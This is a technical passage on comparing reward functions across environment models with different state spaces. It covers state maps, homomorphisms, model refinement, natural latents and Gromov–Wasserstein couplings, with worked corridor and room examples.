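Pairing by episode also assumes that the two encodings of a recorded step refer to the same moment and the same event. This can fail if, for example, two sensors' clocks differ. If a reward's correlation with its own value one step later is r, the distance between the reward and a copy delayed by one step is √((1 − r)/2). For a slowly changing reward with r = 0.9, the distance is 0.22. For a reward that is nonzero only at rare, isolated moments, r is close to 0 and the distance is about 0.71, so a one-step delay makes identical rewards look unrelated.

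The encodings may also capture different parts of the event. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports a small study in which two of the researchers watched videos of trained robots and rated whether each had completed its task. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark's scores at 0.78 on Meta-World, but at only 0.36 on a suite of patient-care tasks and 0.26 on a suite with humanoid robots. The researchers suggest that success in the last two suites depends on things that are hard to see, such as contact force and forward speed. In one video, a robot scratching a patient's arm pressed at one point with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

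A reward on images gives the same value to a gentle touch and a painful one if the two look the same. Each image can then be paired with several physical states, and this blurred pairing again puts a floor under the distance. Suppose 36% of the variance of the state-based reward comes from differences the camera can't see. The averages of the standardised reward over states with the same image then have a standard deviation of √0.64 = 0.8, and the distance between the state-based reward and any image-based reward is at least √(0.2/2) = 0.32. More video doesn't lower this floor, but adding a force sensor to the record might.

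Sometimes no shared episode exists. Kim and colleagues trained REDS on videos of one type of robot arm, and it gave sensible rewards for a video of another arm taking an umbrella out of a stand. An image-based reward can score either arm because both can be filmed. But the arms appear in separate recordings, move at different speeds and have different joints. To compare a reward defined on the first arm's joint angles with one defined on the second's, someone still has to match moments in one recording to moments in the other.

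## Pairing through a map from one model to the other

We can pair two models without a shared recording if we know which old state each new state stands for. Let φ be a map that gives this old state for every new one. From an old reward R we then build a reward on the new model:

R_φ(s, a, s') = R(φ(s), a, φ(s'))

To score a new transition with the pulled-back reward R_φ, we first translate its two states. If the actions have different names, we translate those too. We then look up the translated transition in the old reward. R_φ and the new reward now score the same transitions, so we can compare them with EPIC, DARD or STARC on the new state space.

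The corridor map from earlier is an example. It sends new cells 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to old cells 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4. We call it the merging map because it merges new cells 1 and 2. It turns R₁ into candidate A.

Both rewards are now defined on the new model, so the published regret bounds apply unchanged, although they didn't extend to the coupled distance. They limit the loss, measured by R_φ, from following a policy chosen with the new reward. They don't establish that R_φ still represents the old goal, because that depends on the map.

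With EPIC, canonicalising before or after pulling back gives the same reward, provided that the old state distribution gives each old state the total probability of the new states that map to it. This holds because the canonical formula for R_φ evaluates R only at φ(s), φ(s'), φ(U) and φ(U'). The EPIC distance on the new space then equals the coupled distance with the new weights carried back.

### De Blanc's search for a map

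De Blanc's 2011 method uses the structure of the two models to find φ. It applies to finite state models whose states the agent can't see directly. At each step the agent sends a motor symbol (left or right), the model moves to a new state, and the agent receives a sensor symbol (left end, right end or neither). Each action x has a matrix Tˣ, and each column of Tˣ gives the probabilities of the next state from one current state. Each column of a matrix A gives the probabilities of the sensor symbols in one state. Subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

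De Blanc lets φ be stochastic, so it maps each new state to a probability distribution over old states. He also looks for a second map, written ψ here, from old states to new ones. The pair should depend only on the structure of the models, not on how their states are numbered. If the models are identical apart from numbering, φ should be the renumbering, and if they are nearly identical, φ should be nearly a renumbering.

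He scores a pair of maps by how well each model can simulate the other through them. We can predict the effect of action x in the new model by translating the current state into the old model with φ, applying the old transition matrix T₀ˣ, and translating the result back with ψ. This prediction, ψT₀ˣφ, should be close to the new transition matrix T₁ˣ. In the other direction, φT₁ˣψ should be close to T₀ˣ. The sensor predictions should also agree, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁ψ to A₀.

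He measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q). It is zero when the two distributions are equal and infinite when q gives zero probability to something that can happen under p. For matrices, D adds up the divergences of the columns. The method chooses φ and ψ to minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

The paper's printed formula has ψA₀φ and φA₁ψ in the sensor terms. The matrix sizes in these products don't match, so the version above follows the paper's verbal description.

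De Blanc minimised this by hill-climbing, which starts from a random point and makes small improvements until none is left. The program found several local optima. The table shows the best of ten runs on the corridor.

| New cell | Old cell under φ | Old cell | New cell under ψ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 (0.715), 3 (0.270), 1 (0.014) |
| 3 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 3 | 4 (0.715), 3 (0.283), 1 (0.001) |
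| 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | | |

De Blanc observes that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it. Each old cell returns to itself with probability at least 0.85, but new cell 3 does so with probability only 0.28.

His matrices give an objective value of about 6.9, with only 0.02 from the sensor terms and the rest from the transitions. For example, a step right from new cell 2 always leads to new cell 3, but the prediction through the old corridor puts 0.715 on new cell 4 and only 0.283 on new cell 3. Some error of this kind is unavoidable because the corridors differ in length.

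Each local optimum gives a different map and may give a different pulled-back reward, so a distance may depend on which optimum the search finds. Ten restarts are easy with nine cells in total. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't computationally tractable for large models.

### What the search holds fixed

The method requires both models to use the same motor and sensor alphabets. De Blanc treats these alphabets as fixed properties of the agent's body, so "left" is the same action in both models and "right end" is the same sensor reading.

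Either anchor alone rules out the mirror image, which sends new cell 5 to old cell 1. The agent sees the right end from new cell 5 but the left end from old cell 1, so a sensor term is infinite. The action labels make a transition term infinite too, because stepping left moves the agent from new cell 5 but leaves it in place at old cell 1.

The sensor anchor also rules out the merging map, because the agent sees neither end from new cell 2 but sees the left end from old cell 1. The choice between the merging map and de Blanc's map makes no difference for R₁, since both give candidate A. But it matters for R_left, which rewards arriving in old cell 1. The merging map turns R_left into a reward for arriving in new cell 1 or 2, while de Blanc's map turns it into a reward for arriving in new cell 1 alone. With equal weight on each arrival cell, the EPIC distance between these two versions is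 0.44. Both maps preserve left and right, so choosing between two sensible-looking maps can have a large effect on the distance.

A stochastic map can also change a goal by averaging. For example, the old reward might be 1 for arriving in cell 2. In the old corridor, an agent that starts in cell 2 does equally well by moving back and forth between cells 1 and 2 or between cells 2 and 3, since it gets a reward of 1 every second step either way. Under de Blanc's map, the reward is 1 for arriving in new cell 2 and 0.503 for arriving in new cell 3. The map therefore creates a preference for moving between new cells 2 and 3, which gives about 0.75 per step, over moving between new cells 1 and 2, which gives 0.5.

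De Blanc lists replaced sensors or motors, time steps of different lengths, and continuous models as open problems. Two robots with different bodies raise at least the first problem, so his method doesn't yet cover them.

### Which harmless changes survive translation

A good translation should turn harmless changes to the old reward (positive scaling, potential shaping and S'-redistribution) into harmless changes to the pulled-back reward. Pulling back clearly does this for positive scaling.

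Potential shaping passes it too, whatever the map. For a stochastic φ, let R_φ(s, a, s') be the average of R(X, a, X'), where X is drawn from φ(s) and X' from φ(s'). Shaping the old reward with a potential Φ adds γΦ(X') − Φ(X) inside the average. Let Φ̄(s) be the average of Φ over φ(s). The pulled-back reward then changes by

γΦ̄(s') − Φ̄(s)

which is potential shaping on the new model with potential Φ̄. Under de Blanc's map, the old potentials 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. The derivation uses no transition probabilities, so the map can get the dynamics completely wrong and shaping still survives. It does require the same discount factor in both models. If the new model has shorter time steps and therefore a γ closer to 1, the pulled-back term has the wrong γ in it and is no longer shaping.

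S'-redistribution is more demanding. Let p(x' | x, a) be the old transition probabilities, and let q(x' | s, a) be the probability, in the new model, that the next state maps to x'. The expected rewards for taking action a are

- in the old model: Σ p(x' | φ(s), a) R(φ(s), a, x')
- in the new model: Σ q(x' | s, a) R(φ(s), a, x')

where both sums run over x'. Redistribution changes R while keeping every sum of the first kind fixed. If q and p are equal for every new state and action, it keeps the second kind fixed as well. If they differ anywhere, some redistribution changes the second sum, because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, and we can therefore find a change to R that averages to zero under p but not under q. So redistribution survives exactly when the map respects the dynamics.

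In their work on invariance, Skalse and colleagues proved a stronger result for one state space with two sets of transition probabilities. A redistribution that is harmless under the first set can produce any expected rewards under the second, for all states and actions where the two sets differ. They give transfer from a simulator to the real world as an example of where this matters.

A counterexample in the corridor changes one entry of R₁, so that choosing "right" in old cell 1 and staying there gives 10. This transition never happens in the old corridor, so the altered reward orders all policies exactly as R₁ does, and the STARC distance between them is 0. When both rewards are pulled back through the merging map, the altered one gives 10 for stepping right from new cell 1 to new cell 2, because the map sends both cells to old cell 1 and so turns this ordinary step into the impossible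 transition. The best policy for the pulled-back altered reward moves back and forth between new cells 1 and 2, with a return of 10 + 0.81 × 10 + … = 52.6. Under the pulled-back R₁, that policy has a return of 0, while "always right" has a return of 7.29.

### What this does to the guarantees

STARC's guarantee still holds within the new model if we canonicalise with the new transition probabilities. A small distance between R_φ and the new reward then limits the regret there. But a STARC distance measured in the old model doesn't carry over to the new one. Suppose a learned reward is at distance 0 from the true reward in a simulator, and we pull both back to a more detailed model. As the example shows, the pulled-back learned reward can lead to behaviour that is worthless under the pulled-back true reward.

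EPIC does better here. With uniform coverage of all 32 transitions, the EPIC distance between R₁ and its altered copy is 0.69 in the old corridor. The distance counts a transition that is impossible there, which seems like a mistake when only the old corridor is considered, but is correct once the map makes that transition possible. More generally, a deterministic map leaves an EPIC distance unchanged exactly when the old model's distributions match the new model's distributions mapped back to the old model. EPIC's regret bound then applies in the new model too, with a K that describes policies there.

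One could also canonicalise the old reward with VAL first and pull back the result. All old rewards that order policies identically then give the same pulled-back reward up to scale. This removes the ambiguity by choosing one representative of those rewards, but the choice affects behaviour. In the new corridor, the pulled-back R₁ gives a return of 0 both to "always left" and to the policy that shuttles between new cells 1 and 2. If we apply VAL with a random reference policy first, the returns become −1.7 and 0.09. Neither ordering is clearly the right translation of the old one.

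### Maps that respect the dynamics

A homomorphism is a map under which translating and then acting gives the same result as acting and then translating. It consists of a state map φ and, for each new state s, an action map αₛ, with

q(x' | s, a) = p(x' | φ(s), αₛ(a))

for every action a. Each old action available in φ(s) must also have at least one new action that stands for it. The usual definition requires the rewards to match as well. We leave that out, since whether the rewards match is what we want to measure. Visús and colleagues point out that similarity measures built on homomorphisms can handle different action sets, whereas those built on bisimulation need the same actions in both tasks.

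The simplest examples merge states. The eight-state model adds a lamp to the four-cell corridor. If the lamp switches on and off at random, the map that drops the lamp's state merges the eight states into four and is an exact homomorphism, because the lamp has no effect on movement.

We can now turn an old policy into a new one that looks at the cell and ignores the lamp. The agent visits the cells with the same probabilities as in the old model, so the policy's return under R_φ equals its old return under R. The best and worst possible returns also agree, since knowing the lamp's state can't help an agent earn a reward that doesn't depend on it. A STARC bound on the new model therefore also bounds the regret of old policies under the old reward. The map also preserves redistribution, so the problem in the last example can't arise.

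No homomorphism exists from the five-cell corridor to the four-cell one. One action in new cell 1 leaves the agent in place, so that cell must map to an old cell where staying is possible, which is an end cell. Suppose it maps to old cell 1. The other action must then lead to old cell 2, so new cell 2 maps there. By the same reasoning, new cell 3 maps to old cell 3 and new cell 4 to old cell 4. New cell 5 must also map to old cell 4, because some action in new cell 4 has to stand for staying put. But both actions in new cell 5 lead to new cell 4 or 5, so neither can stand for leaving old cell 4. Mapping new cell 1 to old cell 4 instead leads to the same contradiction at the other end.

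The merging map almost works. If both actions in new cell 1 stand for "left", every step translates correctly and the counterexample disappears. But no action in new cell 1 then stands for "right", because the agent needs two steps to leave the merged pair. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) combines merged states with options, which are courses of action that can last several steps, and shows that this combination can be treated as an approximate homomorphism. An option such as "keep going right until the old cell changes" could stand for "right". However, one old step would then take one or two new steps depending on where the agent starts, so the discounting would no longer match.

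### Approximate homomorphisms

Real models rarely match exactly. The total variation distance between q and p is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of outcomes. Let ε be the largest such distance over all new states and actions. The map is an approximate homomorphism if ε is small.

We can work out what a small ε costs by comparing the value V of an old policy in the old model with the value of its translated version in the new one. The two differ because of an error on the current step, plus γ times the average difference at the next state. The error on the current step is at most ε times a gap g, where g is the largest difference in R + γV between the next states that either model allows after an action. Adding these errors over time, with discounting, gives

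difference in return ≤ εg / (1 − γ)

For example, suppose the new model's state includes whether the corridor floor is wet. On a wet floor, a step right fails 10% of the time and leaves the agent in place. The old model has no slips, so merging wet and dry states gives ε = 0.1. Under R₁ and the policy "always right", the gap in V between slipping and succeeding is at most 1, so the bound is 0.1 × 1 / 0.1 = 1. If the floor is always wet, the return from cell 1 is 7.84 instead of 8.10, a difference of 0.26. Without knowing V, one would have to use 10, the largest gap that rewards between 0 and 1 allow. The bound would then also be 10, which is more than any policy could lose from cell 1.

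Published results bound the loss from making a plan in a model with merged states and using it in the original model. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* builds on one such result, Ravindran and Barto's theorem for approximate homomorphisms. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) proves bounds for several ways of merging similar states, and reports experiments in which merging shrank the state space and made behaviour only slightly worse.

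*Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) relaxes the requirement further. It only requires that situations and actions merged by the map have nearly the same action value, meaning the expected return after taking the action, even if the merged model doesn't predict the next state correctly. This is useful for planning but a poor basis for comparing rewards, because action values depend on the reward. A map that passes this test for the old reward may merge states that need to stay separate under the new one. Matching transition probabilities is a stricter test, but we can apply it without looking at either reward.

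### When the new model splits a state

A homomorphism can preserve the dynamics and still leave the goal unclear. The map that drops the lamp from the state turns R₁ into a reward for reaching the right end whether or not the lamp is on. This is correct if the designers knew that the lamp could be off and didn't care. But the lamp may always have been on when they wrote R₁, and it may have been left out of the old model for that reason. In that case, R₁ gives no information about dark corridors, and many rewards on the new model agree with it when the lamp is on.

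The table shows three of them, with their EPIC distances from the first when the lamp is off half of the time.

| Extension of R₁ | Right end, lamp on | Right end, lamp off | Distance from the first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The lamp doesn't matter | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The lamp must be on | 1 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Arriving in the dark is harmful | 1 | −1 | 0.71 |

Suppose the new reward requires the lamp to be on. Its distance from the old reward is 0.42 under the first extension and 0 under the second. The old reward fits both extensions equally well, so the distance should be reported as a range. If the lamp is off only 1% of the time, the distance between the first two extensions falls to 0.06, but this smaller distance is useful only if a policy trained on the new reward doesn't spend much more time with the lamp off.

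Stuart Armstrong formally defines this problem in *Technical model refinement formalism* (2020). He describes a model as a set of features (such as the temperature of a room), a set of environments (the combinations of feature values that the model allows), and a probability distribution over those environments. A new model refines an old one if a map sends some of the new environments onto all of the old ones and the new probabilities, when translated through that map, are at least as good as the old probabilities. Armstrong leaves open how to balance accuracy and simplicity when comparing the probabilities.

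Armstrong calls a new reward a refactoring of the old one if it equals the pulled-back reward wherever the map applies. There is exactly one refactoring if the map covers every new environment. But if the map covers only the environments where the lamp is on, a refactoring can assign any reward to the environments where it is off. He says that the reward splinters when it doesn't have a unique "natural" refactoring. For instance, if a reward depends on an object's momentum and momentum still makes sense in the new model, the natural refactoring keeps using momentum.

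This definition is weak because it relies on the word "natural", which Armstrong ties to unspecified properties such as simplicity. Ignoring the lamp is arguably the simplest extension of R₁, but someone who needs light to work at the far end of the corridor would reject it. The definition still helps find the states where a human has to decide. A researcher can list the new states that the map doesn't cover, report how much probability the coverage distribution assigns to them, and ask a human about those first.

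### Relations between models

Armstrong's later post, *Generalised models as a category* (2021), replaces the map with a relation, which is a list of permitted pairs of old and new environments. An environment can appear in several pairs. The relation links the models if every set of old environments is at most as probable as the set of all their permitted partners, and the same holds from new to old. Armstrong describes this intuitively as probability flowing between paired environments.

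On finite sets, this condition holds exactly when some coupling of the two distributions uses only permitted pairs, although the post doesn't mention couplings. This follows from the theorem that the largest flow through a network equals the capacity of its narrowest bottleneck. If we send each old environment's probability along the permitted connections, all of it can arrive unless the partners of some set of environments have too little total capacity.

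We can use this to check a proposed correspondence before computing any distance. Suppose we allow only the pairs that have positive probability under de Blanc's φ. The two right ends then have only each other as partners. With equal weights in each corridor, the condition fails, because old cell 4 has a weight of 0.25 and new cell 5 has only 0.20. If we change the old weights to 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, the condition holds. Every coupling that uses only these pairs then matches the right ends only with each other and puts candidate A at distance 0 from R₁.

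The condition involves only probabilities. A relation between states can satisfy it and still turn possible steps into impossible ones, so it doesn't replace the test for a homomorphism. The condition also gives no way to choose the permitted pairs. In the comments, Armstrong says he will work on practical cases first and then see whether the formalism is useful for them.

### When a map is guaranteed to exist

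Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees a map when a variable satisfies mediation (the observations are independent given the variable) and redundancy (each observation alone determines the variable). Pulling back a reward requires only one of these conditions in each model.

Suppose the old reward depends on a variable L, and two observations X₁ and X₂ each determine it, so that L = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Suppose also that X₁ and X₂ are independent given the new model's hidden variable M. Then for any fixed value of M, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent but always equal, which is possible only if both are constant. So M determines L, which gives us a map from the new variable to the old one. To compute the map at a given value of M, we draw X₁ from the new model conditional on that value and apply f₁.

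Suppose a ceiling camera and a floor sensor in the corridor can each detect whether the agent is at the right end. If the new model's hidden state accounts for all the correlation between the two instruments, that state must determine whether the agent is at the right end, and R₁ carries over. A reward for arriving in old cell 2 isn't guaranteed to carry over if the instruments can't distinguish cell 2 from cell 3.

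Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse. Suppose an agent's variable already satisfies mediation, and the agent wants it to be a function of any hidden variable another agent might use. The other agent could use X₁ itself, because X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent once X₁ is known. It could also use X₂, for the same reason. The first agent's variable must therefore be a function of each observation alone, so it satisfies redundancy.

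The result also holds approximately. In terms of entropy, which measures the remaining uncertainty in bits,

H(L | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(L | X₁) + H(L | X₂)

The first term on the right is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share when M is known, and the other two measure how far each observation falls short of determining L. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* proves the theorem in these terms, whereas Wentworth and Lorell use diagrams. In one of their examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether the majority is heads or tails, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always has the same majority, so the coin's bias determines the first majority to within about 0.058 bits.

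But a small entropy doesn't guarantee a small error in the reward. An unpredictable event that happens 0.7% of the time has an entropy of about 0.06 bits. If the old reward gives −1,000 for that event and values near 1 for everything else, the translated reward can be off by about 1,000 in the cases that matter most.

Another problem is that the theorem requires both agents to make the same predictions, and an agent usually replaces its model after the old predictions prove wrong. In the corridor, the old model predicts the reading "right end" after three steps right from the left end, while the new one predicts "neither". According to one reply in the discussion of Wentworth and Lorell's post, the theorems aren't always robust when the agents agree only approximately, although a version based on Solomonoff induction, which favours hypotheses with short programs, is. The two-sensor argument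 above requires only that the two sensors never contradict each other in the new model, so the models can disagree about how often the agent reaches the right end.

Wentworth and Lorell had hoped to cover a broader class of variables, which observations determine only probabilistically. They announced a proof that whenever such a variable exists, a deterministic one does too, but they then found a fatal flaw in the proof, and the question is still open. Another participant in the discussion argues that people often care about things that typical sensors don't come close to determining, a problem that no such proof would solve.

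## Pairing by internal structure alone

De Blanc's search requires both models to have the same sensor and motor symbols, and a shared log requires both to encode the same episodes. Two robots with different bodies may not meet either requirement. Each model still contains information about how its own states relate, such as which are close together and which lie between others. The Gromov–Wasserstein distance uses only this information to choose a pairing.

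### Comparing distances instead of states

Suppose each model has a distance between its own states, d₁ in the first and d₂ in the second. Draw two pairs, (x, y) and (x', y'), independently from a coupling κ. If κ is a good pairing, x and x' should be about as far apart in the first model as y and y' are in the second. The Gromov–Wasserstein distance is the smallest root-mean-square mismatch that any coupling achieves:

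GW² = min over κ of Σ (d₁(x, x') − d₂(y, y'))² κ(x, y) κ(x', y')

where the sum runs over all x, x', y and y'. The formula never uses a distance between x and y, so the two spaces can have nothing in common.

For example, an old model has three rooms, A, B and C, whose centres are 3 metres apart from A to B, 4 from B to C and 5 from A to C. A new model has rooms P, Q and R, whose centres are 5 metres apart from P to Q, 3 from Q to R and 4 from P to R. Each room has weight 1/3. There are six one-to-one pairings between the two sets of rooms.

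| A, B, C paired with | Mismatch for AB, BC, AC | Sum of squares | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P, Q, R | 2, 1, 1 | 6 | 1.33 |
| P, R, Q | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 0.44 |
| Q, P, R | 2, 0, 2 | 8 | 1.78 |
| Q, R, P | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R, P, Q | 1, 1, 2 | 6 | 1.33 |
| R, Q, P | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 0.44 |

The cost is 2/9 of the sum of squares, because each pair of rooms appears twice in the formula with weight 1/9. The fourth pairing has cost 0, and no coupling that splits the rooms' weights can have a lower cost.

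The units of distance don't affect the best coupling. Expanding the square gives a sum over d₁², a sum over d₂², and −2 times the sum of d₁(x, x') d₂(y, y') κ(x, y) κ(x', y'). The first two sums depend only on the distances and the coverage distributions, so the best coupling maximizes the third. Measuring the old building in feet multiplies the third sum by a positive constant, which changes the objective's value but not which coupling is best.

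### Why the search is hard

In ordinary optimal transport, each pair (x, y) has a fixed cost. Here the cost of pairing A with Q depends on how the other rooms are paired, which is why κ appears twice in the formula. With n equally weighted states on each side and one-to-one pairings, finding the best pairing is the quadratic assignment problem. Seyedi, Candelieri and colleagues (2025) note in *Gromov-Wasserstein and optimal transport* that both this problem and the Gromov–Wasserstein distance between finite spaces are NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time.

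Practical solvers improve a coupling step by step. They hold one copy of κ fixed, so that the cost of each pair (x, y) is its average mismatch with the pairs in the current coupling. They then solve an ordinary transport problem with these costs, move κ towards the solution and repeat. For the squared mismatch, computing the costs means multiplying three matrices, which takes on the order of n³ operations per step. Like de Blanc's hill-climbing, the procedure can get stuck in a local optimum. Seyedi and colleagues start the solver from several couplings and keep the best result, which came close to the optimum on their assignment problems.

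Sometimes a faster calculation is enough to show that two models differ. *Weisfeiler-Lehman meets Gromov-Wasserstein* (Chen, Lim and colleagues, 2022) defines a distance between Markov chains whose states carry labels. The calculation first compares how often each label occurs, then how often each occurs among the next states, then among the states after those, and so on. The distance can be computed in polynomial time and is a lower bound on a version of the Gromov–Wasserstein distance for Markov chains. In the corridor example, end cells can be labelled 1 and all other cells 0. Half the cells are ends in the four-cell corridor and two fifths in the five-cell corridor, so under random movement the first comparison gives a distance of 0.1. The corridors therefore can't be relabelled copies of each other. A distance of 0 wouldn't prove that two models are relabelled copies, because some models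 that aren't also have distance 0.

### Choosing a distance inside each model

The result depends on d₁ and d₂, which the user must choose. A common choice is the Euclidean distance between state vectors. For a robot, such a vector may contain positions in metres, joint angles in radians and speeds. Multiplying the whole vector by one factor is harmless, but converting only the angles from radians to degrees makes them count about 57 times as much, which can change the pairing.

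Euclidean distance also ignores walls. Jiang, Tavakoli and Zhao (2022), in *Hitting time for Markov decision process*, propose using the first-hitting time instead, which is the expected number of steps before an agent that follows a given policy first reaches one state from another. It satisfies

T(i → j) = 1 + Σ P(k | i) T(k → j)

when i and j differ, and T(i → i) = 0. The sum runs over the possible next states k. Jiang and colleagues define it for state-action pairs, and let the agent restart with probability 1 − γ at each step so that it eventually reaches every pair that the policy uses. Hitting times are usually asymmetric, but they prove that the Gromov–Wasserstein construction still gives a proper distance. It is 0 exactly when a one-to-one map preserves both the hitting times and how often the policy visits each pair. They report no experiments.

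The three-room example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose that in the old building, C has a door to A and a door to B, but there is a wall between A and B. In the new building, R has a door to P and a door to Q, but there is no door between P and Q. At each step, an agent picks one of two actions at random. In C or R, each action leads through a different door. In the other rooms, one action leads through the only door and the other does nothing. Without restarts, the expected time in both buildings is 2 steps from an outer room to the middle one, 4 steps from the middle room to a given outer one, and 6 steps from one outer room to the other.

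| Distance used | Room paired with C | Distance between rewards for arriving in C and in R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Euclidean | P | 0.87 |
| First-hitting time | R | 0 |

Each pairing perfectly preserves the distances used to find it, so a Gromov–Wasserstein cost of 0 is no evidence that the user chose the right distance. Hitting times seem the better default for comparing rewards, because an agent's return depends on how it can move. But they create a tie that the Euclidean distances didn't have, since A and B can be paired with P and Q either way round.

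Hitting times also depend on the policy. In the corridor, hitting times under a random policy are the same from left to right as from right to left. A policy that prefers "right" breaks this symmetry, but the second model then needs a policy that prefers "right" too, so someone must know which of its actions that is. Swapping the action names in one model also swaps the best pairing. Policies trained on the two rewards would avoid the need for action names, but the rewards would then influence the pairing that is supposed to test them.

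### Imitating an agent with a different body

Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, used the Gromov–Wasserstein distance to train an agent from one demonstration by an expert with a different body. Their method, GWIL, compares the Euclidean distances between state-action pairs in the expert's trajectory with those between pairs in the agent's latest episode. It finds a coupling between the two sets of pairs, then gives each of the agent's pairs a higher reward the less it contributes to the mismatch in distances. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm maximises this reward, and the cycle repeats.

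They tested it on three simulated tasks:

- In a maze that was a mirror image of the expert's, the agent learned an optimal path.
- A cart balancing a pole, with five state and action dimensions, learned to swing the pole up from a demonstration by a pendulum with three.
- A simulated walker learned to move by imitating a "cheetah", a simulated runner with a very different body. Depending on the random seed, it moved either forward or backward.

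A theorem in the paper explains the third result. Suppose there are one-to-one maps between the two bodies' states and between their actions that preserve distances, rewards, transition probabilities and starting states. Then any policy that minimises the Gromov–Wasserstein distance to an optimal expert is isometric to an optimal policy, but not necessarily optimal itself. Two policies are isometric if some one-to-one map between the state-action pairs they visit preserves all distances.

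Suppose the agent in the five-cell corridor starts in the middle cell and gets a reward of 1 for arriving at the right end, with γ = 0.9. "Always right" then returns 9 and "always left" returns 0, yet the Gromov–Wasserstein distance between them is 0. Fickinger and colleagues suggest running several seeds to find an optimal policy, but someone then has to recognise which of the resulting policies is optimal. They also note that their distance ignores the order of events within a trajectory.

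*Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning with Visual Observation* (2023) reports that GWIL didn't perform well in its experiments, even after tuning, when the agent received only the imitation reward. Fickinger and colleagues had reported strong results on a harder version of the cart task and on a maze, but their agent also received a sparse reward for the task itself. An agent can use that reward to learn which of two mirrored behaviours is correct.

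Later methods have mostly improved on GWIL by adding information. Zhu and colleagues point to keypoint-guided transport, which uses known matching pairs when some are available. In *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning*, Chu, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that methods without such information often assume a structure-preserving map between the two domains, although there may be many such maps, possibly infinitely many. Their algorithm, AdaptDICE, learns maps from the new body's states and actions to the old body's, using a few expert demonstrations by the new body and a larger set of imperfect ones. They report consistent gains over earlier methods on simulated robots, with as few as one expert trajectory from the new body.

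### Symmetry

The same ambiguity affects reward comparisons. Reflecting the four-cell corridor swaps cell 1 with cell 4 and cell 2 with cell 3, and leaves every distance between cells unchanged. So if we take any pairing with the five-cell corridor and replace each of the four cells with its reflection, the Gromov–Wasserstein cost stays the same. The costs below use distances measured in cells.

| Pairing of the corridors | Cost |
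| --- | --- |
| Order-preserving | 0.50 |
| Mirrored | 0.50 |
| Half of each | 2.12 |
| Independent | 2.50 |

If a solver happens to find the mirrored pairing, candidate B, which rewards the wrong end, will score exactly as well as candidate A should. A better solver doesn't help, because the two pairings have equal costs. A solver that reaches one of them tends to stay there because mixing in some of the other raises the cost, as the third row shows.

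A solver can also return neither. The entropic version usually starts from the independent coupling, which treats both ends of the old corridor alike. Each step solves a symmetric problem with only one solution, so that solution must be symmetric too. In the final coupling, old cells 1 and 4 therefore have equal shares of new cell 5. That cell has a weight of 0.20, so old cell 4 gets at most 0.10. The same holds for new cell 1. The correlation is therefore at most (0.10 − 0.05)/0.1732 = 0.289 for both A and B, and the two distances are equal and at least 0.596. This result arguably reflects the ambiguity better than picking one end at random, but it doesn't identify the right reward, and a user could mistake it for a disagreement between the rewards.

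More symmetry makes the problem worse. An empty square room looks the same after four rotations (including no rotation) and four reflections, so it has eight equally good pairings with a copy of itself. If the reward is for reaching one corner, only two of the eight pair that corner with itself, so a solver that picks a pairing at random matches the goal correctly a quarter of the time.

Small irregularities break a tie between pairings only weakly. If both sets of three rooms had distances of 3, 3.1 and 5 metres instead of 3, 4 and 5, exchanging the two short distances would produce a mismatch of 0.0044 instead of 0.44. Errors of 6 centimetres in the new building's two short distances would then be enough to make the wrong pairing the best one.

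### Adding labelled features

A fused Gromov–Wasserstein distance adds a term for features that both models record:

(1 − α) Σ c(x, y) κ(x, y) + α Σ (d₁(x, x') − d₂(y, y'))² κ(x, y) κ(x', y')

Here c(x, y) measures how much the features of x and y differ, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to structure. In the corridor, let c be 0 if two cells give the same sensor reading ("left end", "right end" or "neither") and 1 otherwise. The order-preserving pairing matches cells with different readings 10% of the time, and the mirrored pairing does so 50% of the time. Both pairings fit the structure equally well, so the order-preserving one scores better for every α below 1.

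This works only if the feature distinguishes left from right. If the sensor reports just "end" or "not an end", both pairings mismatch 10% of the time and the tie remains. If someone has connected the second robot's left and right sensors the wrong way round, the mirrored pairing wins whenever the feature has any weight (α < 1). Each feature in c is therefore an anchor. Including it requires assuming that its values mean the same thing in both models, and the pairing can be wrong if they don't.

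### Tests where the true matching is known

The corridors have simple, exact distances. Researchers have also tested pairing by internal structure on messier data, using embeddings, the vectors that a neural network produces for texts or images. When two networks embed the same items, or one embeds images and the other embeds their captions, the researchers know the true matching and can hide it from the algorithm.

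In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) matched classes of images with class names. They represented each class by the average embedding of its images, and each name by the average embedding of several phrases containing it. With ten classes, they could check all 3.6 million pairings. Using the best image model, they matched 80% of the classes correctly on one dataset and 100% on another, with a different language model for each, compared with 10% for guessing.

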